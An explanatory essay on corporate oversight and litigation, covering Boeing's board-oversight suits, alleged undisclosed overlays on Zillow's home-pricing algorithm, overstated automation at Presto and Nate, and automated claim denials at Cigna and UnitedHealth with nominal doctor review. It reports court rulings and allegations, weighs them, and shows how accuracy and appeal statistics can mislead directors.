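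The directors' own statements counted against them on whether they knew they were failing in their duty. In March 2019, director Arthur Collins emailed fellow director David Calhoun to propose that the board spend a whole two-day meeting on quality. Zurn took this as a sign that directors knew they should have had structures for receiving safety information. Calhoun had also told journalists that the board had responded quickly and had considered grounding the planes after the first crash. Zurn wrote that the board had "publicly lied" about how it monitored safety.

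The shareholders also argued that the directors had ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash. This claim is hard to combine with the first, but Zurn wrote that she didn't need to decide whether it was valid because the claim about the missing system was enough. She added that even if the directors were right about the system, they had still ignored the crash and what it revealed about the plane.

Zurn dismissed the claim against the officers on procedural grounds, without deciding whether they had done anything wrong, although they were the ones who had known about MCAS. The shareholders hadn't first asked the board to sue. They had a good excuse in the case of the directors, who would have been deciding whether to sue themselves, but they offered none for the claim against the officers. They could have argued, for example, that the officers dominated the board.

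Gaps in the paperwork counted against the directors too. Boeing had produced so many documents that Zurn found it reasonable to infer that if a fact helpful to the directors wasn't in them, it didn't exist. So if a meeting's minutes didn't mention safety, she inferred that the directors hadn't discussed it.

That assumption is proper in a ruling on the pleadings, but parts of the opinion read as though the judge had already decided the facts. Three days later the directors asked her to make clear that she hadn't. Abrams and Shindel objected to the statement that the board had lied, and to a passage that found it unnecessary even to infer what directors knew. They said the shareholders had misquoted Calhoun, who had never claimed that the board met within 24 hours of the Lion Air crash. They also quoted the rest of Collins's email, in which he wrote that he didn't believe Boeing had a systemic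 problem with quality.

The lawyers were right about the law, because no witness had testified and a ruling on a complaint can't establish that anybody lied. Their reading of the email is also at least as natural as the judge's, since a director can suggest doing more about quality without admitting that he knew the board had neglected it. They warned that directors would stop suggesting improvements after accidents if courts treated suggestions as evidence of bad faith.

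### The settlement and the new reports

The parties signed a settlement in November 2021, and the court approved it the following March. Boeing was to receive $237.5 million because the claim belonged to the company. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, the judge's harsh language may have encouraged the settlement, though there is no way of knowing. The settlement ended the case before trial, so no court has decided whether Boeing's directors acted in bad faith.

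The governance terms were meant to fix what the complaint had described. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, her opinion in the second case, lists them:

- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board;
- a safety organisation inside the company that reports both to the chief engineer and to that committee;
- extensive requirements for reporting to the committee and the full board;
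- at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or the oversight of product safety;
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board.

In January 2021 Boeing also entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the Department of Justice agreed to put off a criminal charge concerning the FAA's evaluation of the MAX as long as the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and over $2 billion in compensation, and to improve its compliance programme, including its controls on manufacturing records.

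Board reporting changed substantially. The full board now met at least every two months, and at each meeting it discussed airplane safety and heard from managers on safety, quality and production. The chief safety officer presented twice a year. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received a register of safety risks, progress reports on the system that let employees raise concerns, and reports on accidents and other incidents, which were supposed to reach directors within 24 hours where practicable. The audit committee got an annual report on compliance risks.

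### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX lost a door plug at about 15,000 feet while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the space where some versions of the plane have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the cause to an ordinary repair. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the body of the plane to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets. To reach them, Boeing's workers had to remove the four bolts that held the door plug in place and open it. They replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody inspected the work or recorded the removal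 of the bolts.

Because of that last omission, the directors would not have learned about this plane even from a perfect chain of reports. Boeing's factory records held nothing about the bolts, so managers had no entry to summarise and an auditor had none to sample, whereas the retailer's log held everything an auditor needed to find the wrong refusal. Directors could only have learned that this kind of problem was likely, and the shareholders argued that they had.

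After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 planes, stopped Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 a month, and audited the company. The audit identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, several involving failures by Boeing and Spirit to meet quality-control requirements. The NTSB later described the mistakes behind the accident as symptoms of systemic problems. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but a federal judge who rejected the resulting plea deal said it wasn't clear how the company had broken it. In May 2025 the department and Boeing reached a new agreement that required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the families of those killed in the 2018 and 2019 crashes.

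### Why 95 pages of warnings failed

In the second suit, shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. They could hardly claim that the board had no reporting system, so they based their case on the reports. Ninety-five pages of their complaint described what directors had read over three years, and they argued that nearly every update on manufacturing risk was a red flag the board had ignored.

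Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Treating so many routine reports as warnings, she wrote, risked turning good practice into evidence of disloyalty. The defendants had put it more bluntly, saying that if everything is a red flag, then nothing is. She took from earlier Delaware cases several requirements that a red flag has to meet besides being unmistakable:

- It must indicate that the company is breaking the law or is otherwise heading for serious harm.
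- Directors must actually have seen it, or it must have been visible to a careful observer.
- The misconduct it points to must be sufficiently similar to what later went wrong, so that the board's failure to act caused the harm.

The alleged warnings failed for different reasons:

| What directors read about | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| An inexperienced workforce and a very hard recruiting market | Business risk |
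| Defective parts from Spirit, repairs to them, and work done out of sequence | Business risk |
| Letters of investigation and formal actions from the FAA | The complaint didn't show that directors knew what these concerned |
| Workers wrongly certifying steps as complete | Managers were working on it |
| Debris left in planes, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, alleged pressure on safety staff | No pleaded connection to the blowout |

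The largest group failed because it concerned business risk rather than legal risk. Legal risk is the risk that the company breaks the law, and business risk is the risk that it loses money on a lawful choice. The retailer's agent creates a legal risk if it refuses refunds that consumer law guarantees, and a business risk if it pays too many doubtful claims because the company would rather keep its customers happy. Hiring thousands of new workers after a pandemic and buying most of a plane's body from one supplier are both lawful, even if they lead to more mistakes.

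Delaware courts treat business risk and legal compliance differently because directors have wide discretion over business risks but none to break the law. Business decisions rarely have one right answer, and a judge who knows the outcome is badly placed to say what a sensible director would have done. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that calls business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance "black and white". In another ruling she cited, from 2022, the judge wrote that no Delaware case had yet imposed oversight liability purely for failing to monitor business risk, though the judge could imagine an extreme case that might.

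In a factory, business risk and legal risk are harder to separate. A new worker who forgets a bolt costs the company money and may also break the rules it must follow to be allowed to build planes. The inexperienced workforce that directors read about was therefore a business risk that could become a legal one on any shift.

The dispute over whether the directors saw the warning concerned the removal of parts, the process that went wrong on the Alaska Airlines plane. Boeing must keep records when workers take parts out and put them back. The audit committee received annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 stating that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders inferred that some of these concerned removal records, because a later plea agreement mentioned FAA actions on that subject since 2019. Zurn replied that the complaint did not show that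 the directors had known what the letters were about.

Stamping was the hardest issue to decide. Workers stamp a record to certify that they have finished a step or an inspection, and some had done so incorrectly. For two years, the board's committees read about this and about plans to correct it through new training, clearer instructions and an analysis of the causes. Yet the 2023 report said the error rate had stayed steady since 2021 and the efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn concluded that directors had seen a continuing risk that managers were working on, so the reports didn't oblige the board to step in.

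The remaining warnings concerned problems that nobody had linked to the missing bolts. Debris and lost tools inside planes can be dangerous, but the complaint didn't allege that either had contributed to this accident or any other recent one. If shareholders didn't have to connect the warnings to the harm, they could wait for any accident and then search three years of papers for something that had worried somebody. But the requirement also protects a board that ignores ten serious problems from this kind of claim if an eleventh causes the harm.

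The alleged warnings most closely related to the accident helped the shareholders least. Inexperience and missing removal records both contributed to the blowout, but inexperience counted as a business risk and the reports hadn't mentioned the missing records. Stamping was clearly a legal matter that directors had read about repeatedly, but the managers' efforts to address it were enough to protect the board.

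The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly approved production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely or lawfully. They compared Boeing to Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly broken mine-safety law deliberately. Zurn saw no resemblance, because the complaint itself showed that Boeing had delayed its targets when problems arose. For example, it moved the date for building 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to mid-2023. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, a law firm's summary by Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, credits the board with agreeing to slow production for quality and safety. That is a little generous, since the opinion mostly describes managers changing the dates, sometimes because Boeing couldn't keep to its schedule.

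The claims against the officers were dismissed along with those against the directors. Zurn held that the board could decide whether Boeing should sue its officers, because most of the directors faced no real prospect of liability.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

The board's reports didn't tell directors about MCAS before the failure in October 2018, or about missing bolts before the one in January 2024. The first board faced a claim serious enough to settle for $237.5 million, while the second won a dismissal, mostly because it had tried harder to find out about problems. Reporting can therefore protect directors even when it doesn't reveal the failure that occurs.

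The comparison is imperfect. The first suit followed 346 deaths and included allegations that a director had misled the public, which no doubt influenced the judge. The second followed eight minor injuries. Both rulings were made without a trial and took the pleaded facts as true, so the cases differ in how the complaints described the boards. Both rulings also came from a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court can reverse them on appeal, as it did in *Marchand*.

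There is still a good case for the rule. If any report of a problem could later serve as proof that directors ignored it, boards would be safer asking for fewer reports, and Boeing's board already asked for few before 2019. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) quotes a lawyer at the firm Wachtell who welcomes the second ruling as a reminder that a documented, good-faith effort to monitor helps protect directors against these claims. Ervine adds that good records may persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue at all. Law firms that advise boards have an interest in saying so, but the point about incentives holds regardless. The dismissal did not let Boeing itself off, since the FAA limited its production and the Department of Justice reopened a case that had been close to expiring.

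The objection to the rule is that it rewards activity, which is easy to produce. If a manager reports a problem along with a plan to fix it, the board seems to have a defence even if the plan doesn't work. Stamping was a matter of law, and the company had promised prosecutors better manufacturing records, yet the board received about two years of reports in which the figure did not improve. The court did not say how many more years without improvement would have been a red flag. This is the weakest part of the ruling. A judge could have accepted the rest and still let the stamping claim go forward, although the shareholders would then have had to show that false stamps were connected to bolts that nobody had recorded at all.

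The treatment of the FAA's letters creates a worse incentive. Directors were safer from liability because the report mentioned the regulator's formal action but, as far as the complaint showed, not the reasons for it, which a careful director would have asked about. A board that kept its reports vague on purpose would be acting in bad faith and should lose this protection, but shareholders would have to prove that intent using the same vague documents.

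On balance, the rule seems right for deciding whether directors should personally pay damages, which is a harsh penalty for a bolt left out at the Renton factory. But it is a poor test of whether a company's reporting works, because a court can dismiss a case when shareholders fail to plead bad faith, even if the next missing bolt or the next MCAS would not appear in the board's papers.

Shareholders also sued in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that Boeing and its directors had misled investors about the company's safety oversight, and that court declined to dismiss the claims. Zurn gave this decision little weight in her own case because a claim about how a company described its oversight is different from a claim about the oversight itself. So directors who had monitored enough to defeat one suit still had to defend another over how the company had described that monitoring.

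## Zillow's pricing algorithm and what investors were told

Investors, like directors, learn about an automated system mostly from what executives say about it. Zillow, a US property website company, used software to price homes and then bought them. In 2021 its executives attributed much of a jump in purchases to better pricing software. Shareholders later alleged in a securities class action that managers had been adding several per cent to the software's prices. Zillow agreed to settle in October 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether the allegation is true.

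### How Zillow Offers priced a home

Zillow used to earn most of its money from advertising and from fees for referring customers to estate agents. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), a ruling on whether the shareholders' suit could go ahead, describes the pricing as the complaint presented it:

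1. Zillow's software estimated the home's current value, a figure that Zillow calls the Zestimate.
2. If the owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the estimate.
3. Other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how much its value would change in the meantime.
4. Zillow made an offer based on the result.

In February 2021 Zillow removed the expert from this process in some markets and used the Zestimate as its initial offer. That brought Zillow Offers closer to an autonomous system, although managers could still change how it set prices.

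The prediction in the third step was the risky part. Zillow could check an estimate of a home's current value against recent sales nearby, but it had no similar check on the price a home would sell for months later. Zillow was also in a hurry, because its chief executive, Richard Barton, had set a target of 5,000 homes a month and a rival, Opendoor, had started four years earlier.

### 2021, quarter by quarter

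Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, far fewer than it had planned. House prices were rising faster than its software predicted, so its offers were too low to attract many sellers. A senior vice president called the shortfall "code red", according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in the shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). On 4 May, the chief financial officer, Allen Parker, gave investors a milder account. He said that purchases were "not quite at the pace we planned" and that Zillow was refining its models to catch up with prices.

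Zillow as a whole made a record profit of $52 million that quarter. Fortune (2022) partly credits Zillow Offers and says the company then sped up its buying. Blake (2021), a property journalist, wrote that Zillow made its money from advertising and lost money on homes. Both accounts could be true if Zillow made a profit on individual homes that didn't cover the cost of running the home-buying business.

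On 15 June, Zillow announced an upgrade that let the Zestimate "react more quickly to current market trends". The shareholders alleged that by then managers had given up on catching up with Opendoor using the software's own prices. Under a plan called Project Ketchup, they added percentages, called "overlays", to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had suggested. From about the start of June until August, overlays allegedly raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% across all markets. Some employees complained in meetings and chat channels that Zillow was paying too much. According to the complaint, managers mostly ignored them or told them that the model was working as intended.

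Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and sold 2,086 (Inman, 2021). When Zillow presented these results on 5 August, Parker said that the faster buying showed confidence "resulting from the progress we have made in strengthening our pricing models" and in automating the early steps of a purchase. Zillow also credited strong customer demand. Neither Parker nor Barton mentioned the overlays. According to the transcript, Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), the company did say it had been "testing pricing elasticity", which means finding out how many more owners sell when offered higher prices.

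In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes, five times as many as in the first. On 13 September the chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told an investment conference that Zillow had made nearly 6% on each home in the second quarter, and that some of the improvement was "durable" because Zillow was renovating and selling more efficiently. The shareholders alleged that Zillow had in fact cut what it paid contractors, and that contractors had refused jobs in response. Unrepaired homes piled up, and Zillow paid interest on them.

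The end came quickly. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later ruling in the same case, Judge Thomas Zilly sets out the sequence:

- On 18 October, Zillow confirmed that it would buy no more homes that year, and blamed a backlog in renovations.
- On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed many homes for less than it had paid.
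- On 1 November, Bloomberg reported that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion.
- On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off a quarter of its workforce. It said it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough for the business to be safe.

Zillow wrote down the value of the homes in its accounts by $304 million and warned that the total write-down could reach $569 million. Its share price fell by 32% in two days.

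### How overpaying can look like growth

In this invented example, a company like Zillow considers buying a house in June. Its software predicts that the house will sell for $400,000 in October. Repairs, interest and selling costs will come to $30,000, so the company would break even by paying $370,000. The owner turns down that price. The company then adds a 6% overlay, raising its offer to $392,200, and the owner accepts. Even if the software's prediction is exactly right, the company will lose $22,200.

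The second-quarter results contain no sign of this loss. The house counts as one more purchase, and it appears in the accounts at the price the company paid. The reported margin comes from homes *sold* that quarter, such as an identical house next door that the company bought in February without an overlay:

| | Bought in February | Bought in June |
|---|---|---|
| Software's prediction of the resale price | $380,000 | $400,000 |
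| Price paid | $350,000 | $392,200 |
| Repairs, interest and selling costs | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Actual resale price | $400,000 in June | $390,000 in October |
| Profit or loss | $20,000 profit | $32,200 loss |

The February house made money because prices rose faster than the software predicted. A director reading the second-quarter figures would see more purchases and a 5% margin, and would probably approve of both. The company reports the loss on the June house only when it sells the house or writes down its value because it expects to sell at a loss, as Zillow did with thousands of homes at once.

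A report on the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't help much either. The software predicted that the June house would sell for $400,000 and it sold for $390,000, an error of about 2.5%. That error would look respectable in a board paper, but the company lost more than $30,000 because it had paid more than the software recommended. When people adjust a system's output, an accuracy figure doesn't measure the company's actual decisions. To see the problem, directors would need the software's price, the adjustment and the result for each home.

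The same three numbers could have settled what went wrong at Zillow. The company blamed its forecasts in November 2021, while the shareholders blamed the overlays. Zillow disclosed that it had overpaid by an average of 5% to 7%, and Zilly noted that the overlays were about the same size. This suggests that the overlays caused the overpayment, but Zillow could have overpaid by a similar amount without them if the housing market had cooled faster than forecast. The forecasts and the overlays probably both contributed.

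### When praise for an algorithm becomes fraud

Rule 10b-5, made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Investors who sue under it must prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, that the statement was connected to a purchase or sale of securities, that they relied on it, and that it caused them an economic loss.

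The shareholders sued Zillow, Barton, Parker and Wacksman on behalf of everyone who had bought its shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. On 7 December 2022 Judge Zilly let almost all of the case proceed. Like the judge in the Boeing suits, he was ruling on a complaint, so he had to accept the facts it alleged as true.

A company has no general duty to explain its algorithms to investors, but if it praises them, it must also disclose any facts needed to keep the praise from misleading. To show falsity, the shareholders therefore didn't need to show that Zillow's models had failed to improve. If overlays caused purchases to double, crediting the models was misleading even if they had improved. Zilly wrote that Zillow had a duty not to let the market believe it was automating its pricing further when, according to the complaint, it had introduced overlays that reduced automation.

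Zillow argued that its claim to be "back on track" was puffery, the legal term for a statement too vague to be false. Judge Zilly disagreed because the same passage gave the number of homes bought and linked it to customer demand and better pricing models, which somebody could check. The law also protects predictions if they come with meaningful warnings or if the speaker didn't actually know they were false. Zilly dismissed the claim over Wacksman's "durable" remarks on this ground. A company therefore faces much less legal risk when it predicts that its algorithm will improve than when it says the algorithm already has.

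A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Most changes to a company's software wouldn't be material. But Zillow Offers brought in about 60% of the company's revenue, and the value of its growth depended heavily on whether it came from better predictions or from higher offers.

The complaint has to support an inference that the speakers misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and that inference must be at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. Recklessness here means ignoring a danger of misleading investors so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. The shareholders relied on former employees, who said that managers had discussed the overlays at monthly planning meetings and at a company-wide meeting that Barton attended. Zillow had also given staff Project Ketchup T-shirts and water bottles that looked like ketchup bottles.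 Zilly found it hard to believe that the top executives hadn't known about a project of this size in the company's most important business.

An executive who hadn't heard of the overlays would have had a good defence. An accountability gap can therefore protect the people at the top from a fraud claim, unless they were reckless in not finding out.

Few investors listen to earnings calls, so courts presume that the share price in an efficient market reflects a company's public statements, and that anyone who buys at that price has relied on them. A defendant can rebut this by showing that the statements didn't affect the price. The shareholders claimed only that Zillow's August statements had kept an inflated price from falling, not that they had pushed it up. Their evidence was the drop in the share price in October and November, so the two sides disputed for the next four years whether the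 bad news had corrected the earlier statements.

### Zillow's defence

Zillow denied fraud throughout and argued that there was no real distinction between adjusting its models and adjusting the prices they produced. Judge Zilly rejected this argument because it contradicted the complaint, but it deserves a better answer. People choose the settings of any pricing model, and according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Zillow had coded its overlays into the company's system, which then added them automatically. Such a price is hard to classify as human or automated. But this matters less to investors than whether Zillow had become better at predicting prices or had just agreed to pay more.

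Zillow also argued that it had told the market enough. On the August call, it said that its profit per home was above its target range of plus or minus 2% and that it expected to return to that range. Raising offers is an obvious way to do that. The alleged overlays, which raised offers by roughly 4% to 8%, would have brought the second quarter's margin of 5.76% almost exactly into the target range if prices had kept rising as they had in the spring. Project Ketchup may therefore have been a reasonable business decision that turned out badly. Zillow's lawyers said much the same in a court filing quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*, describing a new line of business whose risks the company had disclosed.

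This is Zillow's best argument. It explains why managers raised the offers, but not why executives credited the models for the result. An investor could have worked out from "testing pricing elasticity" that Zillow was experimenting with higher offers, but not that it had raised offers by 4% to 8% in every market.

Zillow's last main argument was about timing. It said it hadn't revealed the overlays until 9 and 17 November, after the shares had fallen, so the news that caused the fall couldn't have corrected any false impression about them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors had known enough in August. Judge Zilly wasn't persuaded, and on 23 August 2024 he certified the class, allowing the investors to sue as a group.

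In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision to let the case continue as a class action. The judges compared Zillow's August statements about "progress" in its pricing models with its admission three months later that it couldn't forecast prices. They considered the two a close enough match, even though the later statements didn't mention overlays. They were ruling only on whether the class action could continue, and made no finding that anybody had lied.

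### The settlement, and the board

Zillow appealed to the US Supreme Court. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the appeal, warning that the Ninth Circuit's approach would expose companies to costly lawsuits. On 5 October 2026, the court declined to hear the case. Both sides had asked to move the trial from April to August 2027, according to RISMedia's *Zillow, MRED and Compass Complete Two Days of Testimony* (2026). They settled about three weeks after the Supreme Court's decision.

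Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, reported that Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash, of which insurance would cover about $48 million. A judge still has to approve the settlement. In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2026) recorded a cost of $165 million after insurance, which turned a small profit into a loss of $158 million. Unlike Boeing, which received the money in its settlement, Zillow has to pay, so the cost falls on its current shareholders, some of whom bought shares long after Zillow Offers closed.

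None of these rulings describes what Zillow's board was told. The shareholders sued three executives over their public statements, and the former employees described staff and planning meetings, not board meetings. In 2022, other shareholders brought derivative suits against directors and executives in federal and state courts in Washington. According to Zillow's annual reports, the plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had failed to maintain effective internal controls, and that this caused the losses from closing Zillow Offers. Both courts put the suits on hold that year, before ruling on what the directors knew.

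### Presto's drive-through orders

Zillow's managers allegedly changed what its software produced, while at Presto Automation people did much of the work that the company credited to its software. Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders by voice. On 14 January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, found in an order that Presto had misled investors about the system between November 2021 and May 2023. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders had needed human help. The company had also failed to disclose that its earlier units ran on another company's speech recognition.

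Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but imposed no fine, partly because Presto had cooperated and was short of money. The case had a different legal basis from Zillow's. The SEC used section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which requires proof only of negligence, so it didn't have to show that any executive knew the claims were false. It also found that Presto lacked adequate procedures for ensuring that its public filings were accurate. A company can break the rule requiring such procedures without anybody intending to deceive, which makes this the part of the order that a board can do most about.

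Directors could easily miss a problem like Presto's. In the hypothetical board paper described earlier, the retailer's refund agent closes 85% of cases without staff. That would still be true if contractors abroad were finishing half of those cases, because contractors aren't staff. A director would have to ask how many cases the software completed without human help, and what the company paid the people who helped with the rest.

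The SEC brought a more serious case of this kind in April 2025 against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. It alleged that he had raised more than $42 million from investors by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers mostly entered them by hand. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud the same day and alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero. The ban on misleading investors applies to private companies like Nate as well as listed ones like Presto.

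## Automated claim denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Patients are suing two large American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth. They allege that both companies promised to have medical staff decide their claims but left the decisions to software, the reverse of what happened at Presto. Both companies dispute the allegations, and neither case has reached trial.

Cigna's PxDx compares billing codes, while UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

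### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". A clinic that bills Cigna enters a code for the treatment and one or more codes for the patient's condition. PxDx compares the condition codes with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. If none match, a Cigna doctor can deny the claim.

Suppose a woman with osteoporosis has a vitamin D test, and the clinic enters only the code for fatigue. If Cigna's list for that test includes osteoporosis but not fatigue, her claim fails the check. A doctor who opened her file would see the osteoporosis and could approve the claim.

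In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients allege that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the files. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises their complaint. Doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These figures come from a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

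At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor working full-time could have signed them all in two and a half weeks. If doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full-time for the two months.

The average of 1.2 seconds per claim could reflect a doctor spending ten minutes on a batch of 500, rather than looking at each claim individually. Ten minutes might be enough to check that the rule behind the batch makes medical sense, but not to learn anything about 500 patients.

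Cigna says that PxDx isn't AI and only matches codes. In *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar suit in Connecticut, the company argued that the patients had relied on a "misleading" news article and misunderstood its process, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The dispute is over whether a doctor who signs 500 denials at once has approved each one. Cigna may well be right that PxDx isn't AI, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because an insurer can deny as many claims with a simple list as with a neural network.

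There is a reasonable case for deciding cheap, routine claims by rule, because reading a whole file might cost more than the test and a rule treats patients with the same codes alike. But the patients say Cigna's plans promised them a decision by a medical director, and an insurer that wants to decide by rule can write that into the plan.

### How nH Predict estimates recovery

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run and mostly taxpayer-funded alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The plans cover post-acute care, such as several weeks in a nursing facility after a stroke. The insurer decides before or during the stay whether to pay, so patients who lose coverage must leave or pay for the care themselves.

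nH Predict was the work of naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The patients describe it in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The system compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. From this it estimates how long the patient will need to stay and sets a target discharge date. The patients allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the estimate ran out, whatever the treating doctor recommended.

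Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the suit, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from 1 to 20 July and then told him that further days weren't medically necessary. His physical therapist's notes still recorded "Paralysis/Weakness". His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died a year later.

The complaint also alleges, based on reporting by the medical news site STAT, that UnitedHealth set its staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict estimated, and disciplined or fired people who departed from the estimates. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If it applied to an average, an employee with 100 such patients could allow 20 extra days in total, and one patient who needed ten more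 days would use half of them.

UnitedHealth says the suit rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum calls the system a care-support tool and says physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to the law firm note *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, from ArentFox Schiff. A judge wrote in 2025 that the company denied "any use" of nH Predict, but its lawyers have since said it began using the system in July 2019. The company was presumably denying only that it used the system to decide claims.

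If the 1% target existed, it would also have undermined the most obvious test of the system, which is to compare its estimates with actual stays. Suppose nH Predict estimates 16 days for a patient who needs 24. The insurer stops paying on day 16, and she goes home because she can't afford to stay. Her record shows a 16-day stay, so the estimate looks right. A director who asked how accurate nH Predict was could receive a high accuracy figure that measured only how closely staff had followed its estimates. If the company added her stay to the database, her record would also help to justify short estimates for later patients.

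### "A doctor decides every case"

Nominal human review means that a person formally approves a system's decisions but lacks the time or information to change them. The allegations about PxDx closely fit this definition. The allegations about nH Predict involve a variation in which staff could have read the patient's records but risked their jobs if they acted on them.

Either company could have told its board that a doctor decides every case in which it refuses care as medically unnecessary. That would be formally true even at 1.2 seconds per case, because a licensed doctor signed every denial and could have refused to sign. An auditor could confirm it by checking a sample of denials for a doctor's signature, a valid licence and a letter sent to the patient on time, and every denial in the sample might pass.

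The sentence would mislead because most readers assume that someone who decides a case has looked at it. Directors are especially likely to assume this, since worry about the software is probably what led them to ask about human review. The answer reassures them without giving them any information about the review.

They could learn more from four figures:

- the typical time a doctor spends on a denial;
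- the share of denials in which the doctor opened the patient's file;
- the share of proposed denials that doctors overrule;
- how the company treats staff who often overrule the system.

The third figure is the hardest to interpret. If doctors overrule 3 proposed denials in 10,000, the software may be nearly perfect, or the doctors may hardly be looking. The company can find out by adding some proposed denials that it knows are wrong and stopping them before they reach a patient. The review is working if doctors catch 95 out of 100 of these, but if they catch only two, they are signing denials without really checking them.

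More thorough review might not improve decisions, because doctors who read every page also make mistakes and disagree with each other. But a board that knows the review is nominal can at least decide whether the rule is good enough to use without review.

### Why appeals don't give the error rate

Insurers count the results of patients' appeals, but these results can mislead a board that treats them as an independent check on the system. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that more than 90% of appealed denials are overturned. From the second figure, the patients conclude that nH Predict has a 90% error rate.

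Both numbers are uncertain. The 0.2% comes from a study by the health research organisation KFF of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. The study did not cover Medicare Advantage, whose members may appeal more or less often. The patients allege the 90% "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

Taking both figures as given, suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials:

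1. Patients appeal against 0.2% of them, or 200.
2. They win 90% of those appeals, or 180.
3. The insurer's dashboard therefore shows that 0.18% of denials were overturned (180 ÷ 100,000).

A director would probably find 0.18% reassuring, while the patients' lawyers would quote the 90%. Both figures describe the same 180 cases, and neither is the system's error rate. Even if every appeal reached the right result, nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials. If all of those were right, the error rate would be 0.18%, and if all of them were wrong it would be 99.98%. The appeals can't narrow it down any further, because the result depends on who chooses to appeal:

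| Wrong denials in 100,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal | Dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 18% | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| 20,000 (20%) | 0.9% | 0.025% | 0.18% |
| 90,000 (90%) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.18% |

The error rate is 90% only in the last row, where patients with a good case are no more likely to appeal than patients with a bad one. That seems unlikely, although very ill patients may be the most likely to have a good case and the least able to appeal.

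The dashboard figure also depends on how many patients appeal, so it can change even if the system doesn't. If 10% of patients appealed and still won 90% of the time, the figure would rise from 0.18% to 9%. An insurer could lower it again by making the appeal form longer so that fewer patients appeal.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong on the information available, since a patient may win by sending a document that was missing the first time. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth usually gave up or paid when an appeal reached a judge, in which case nobody ruled on whether the denial was right.

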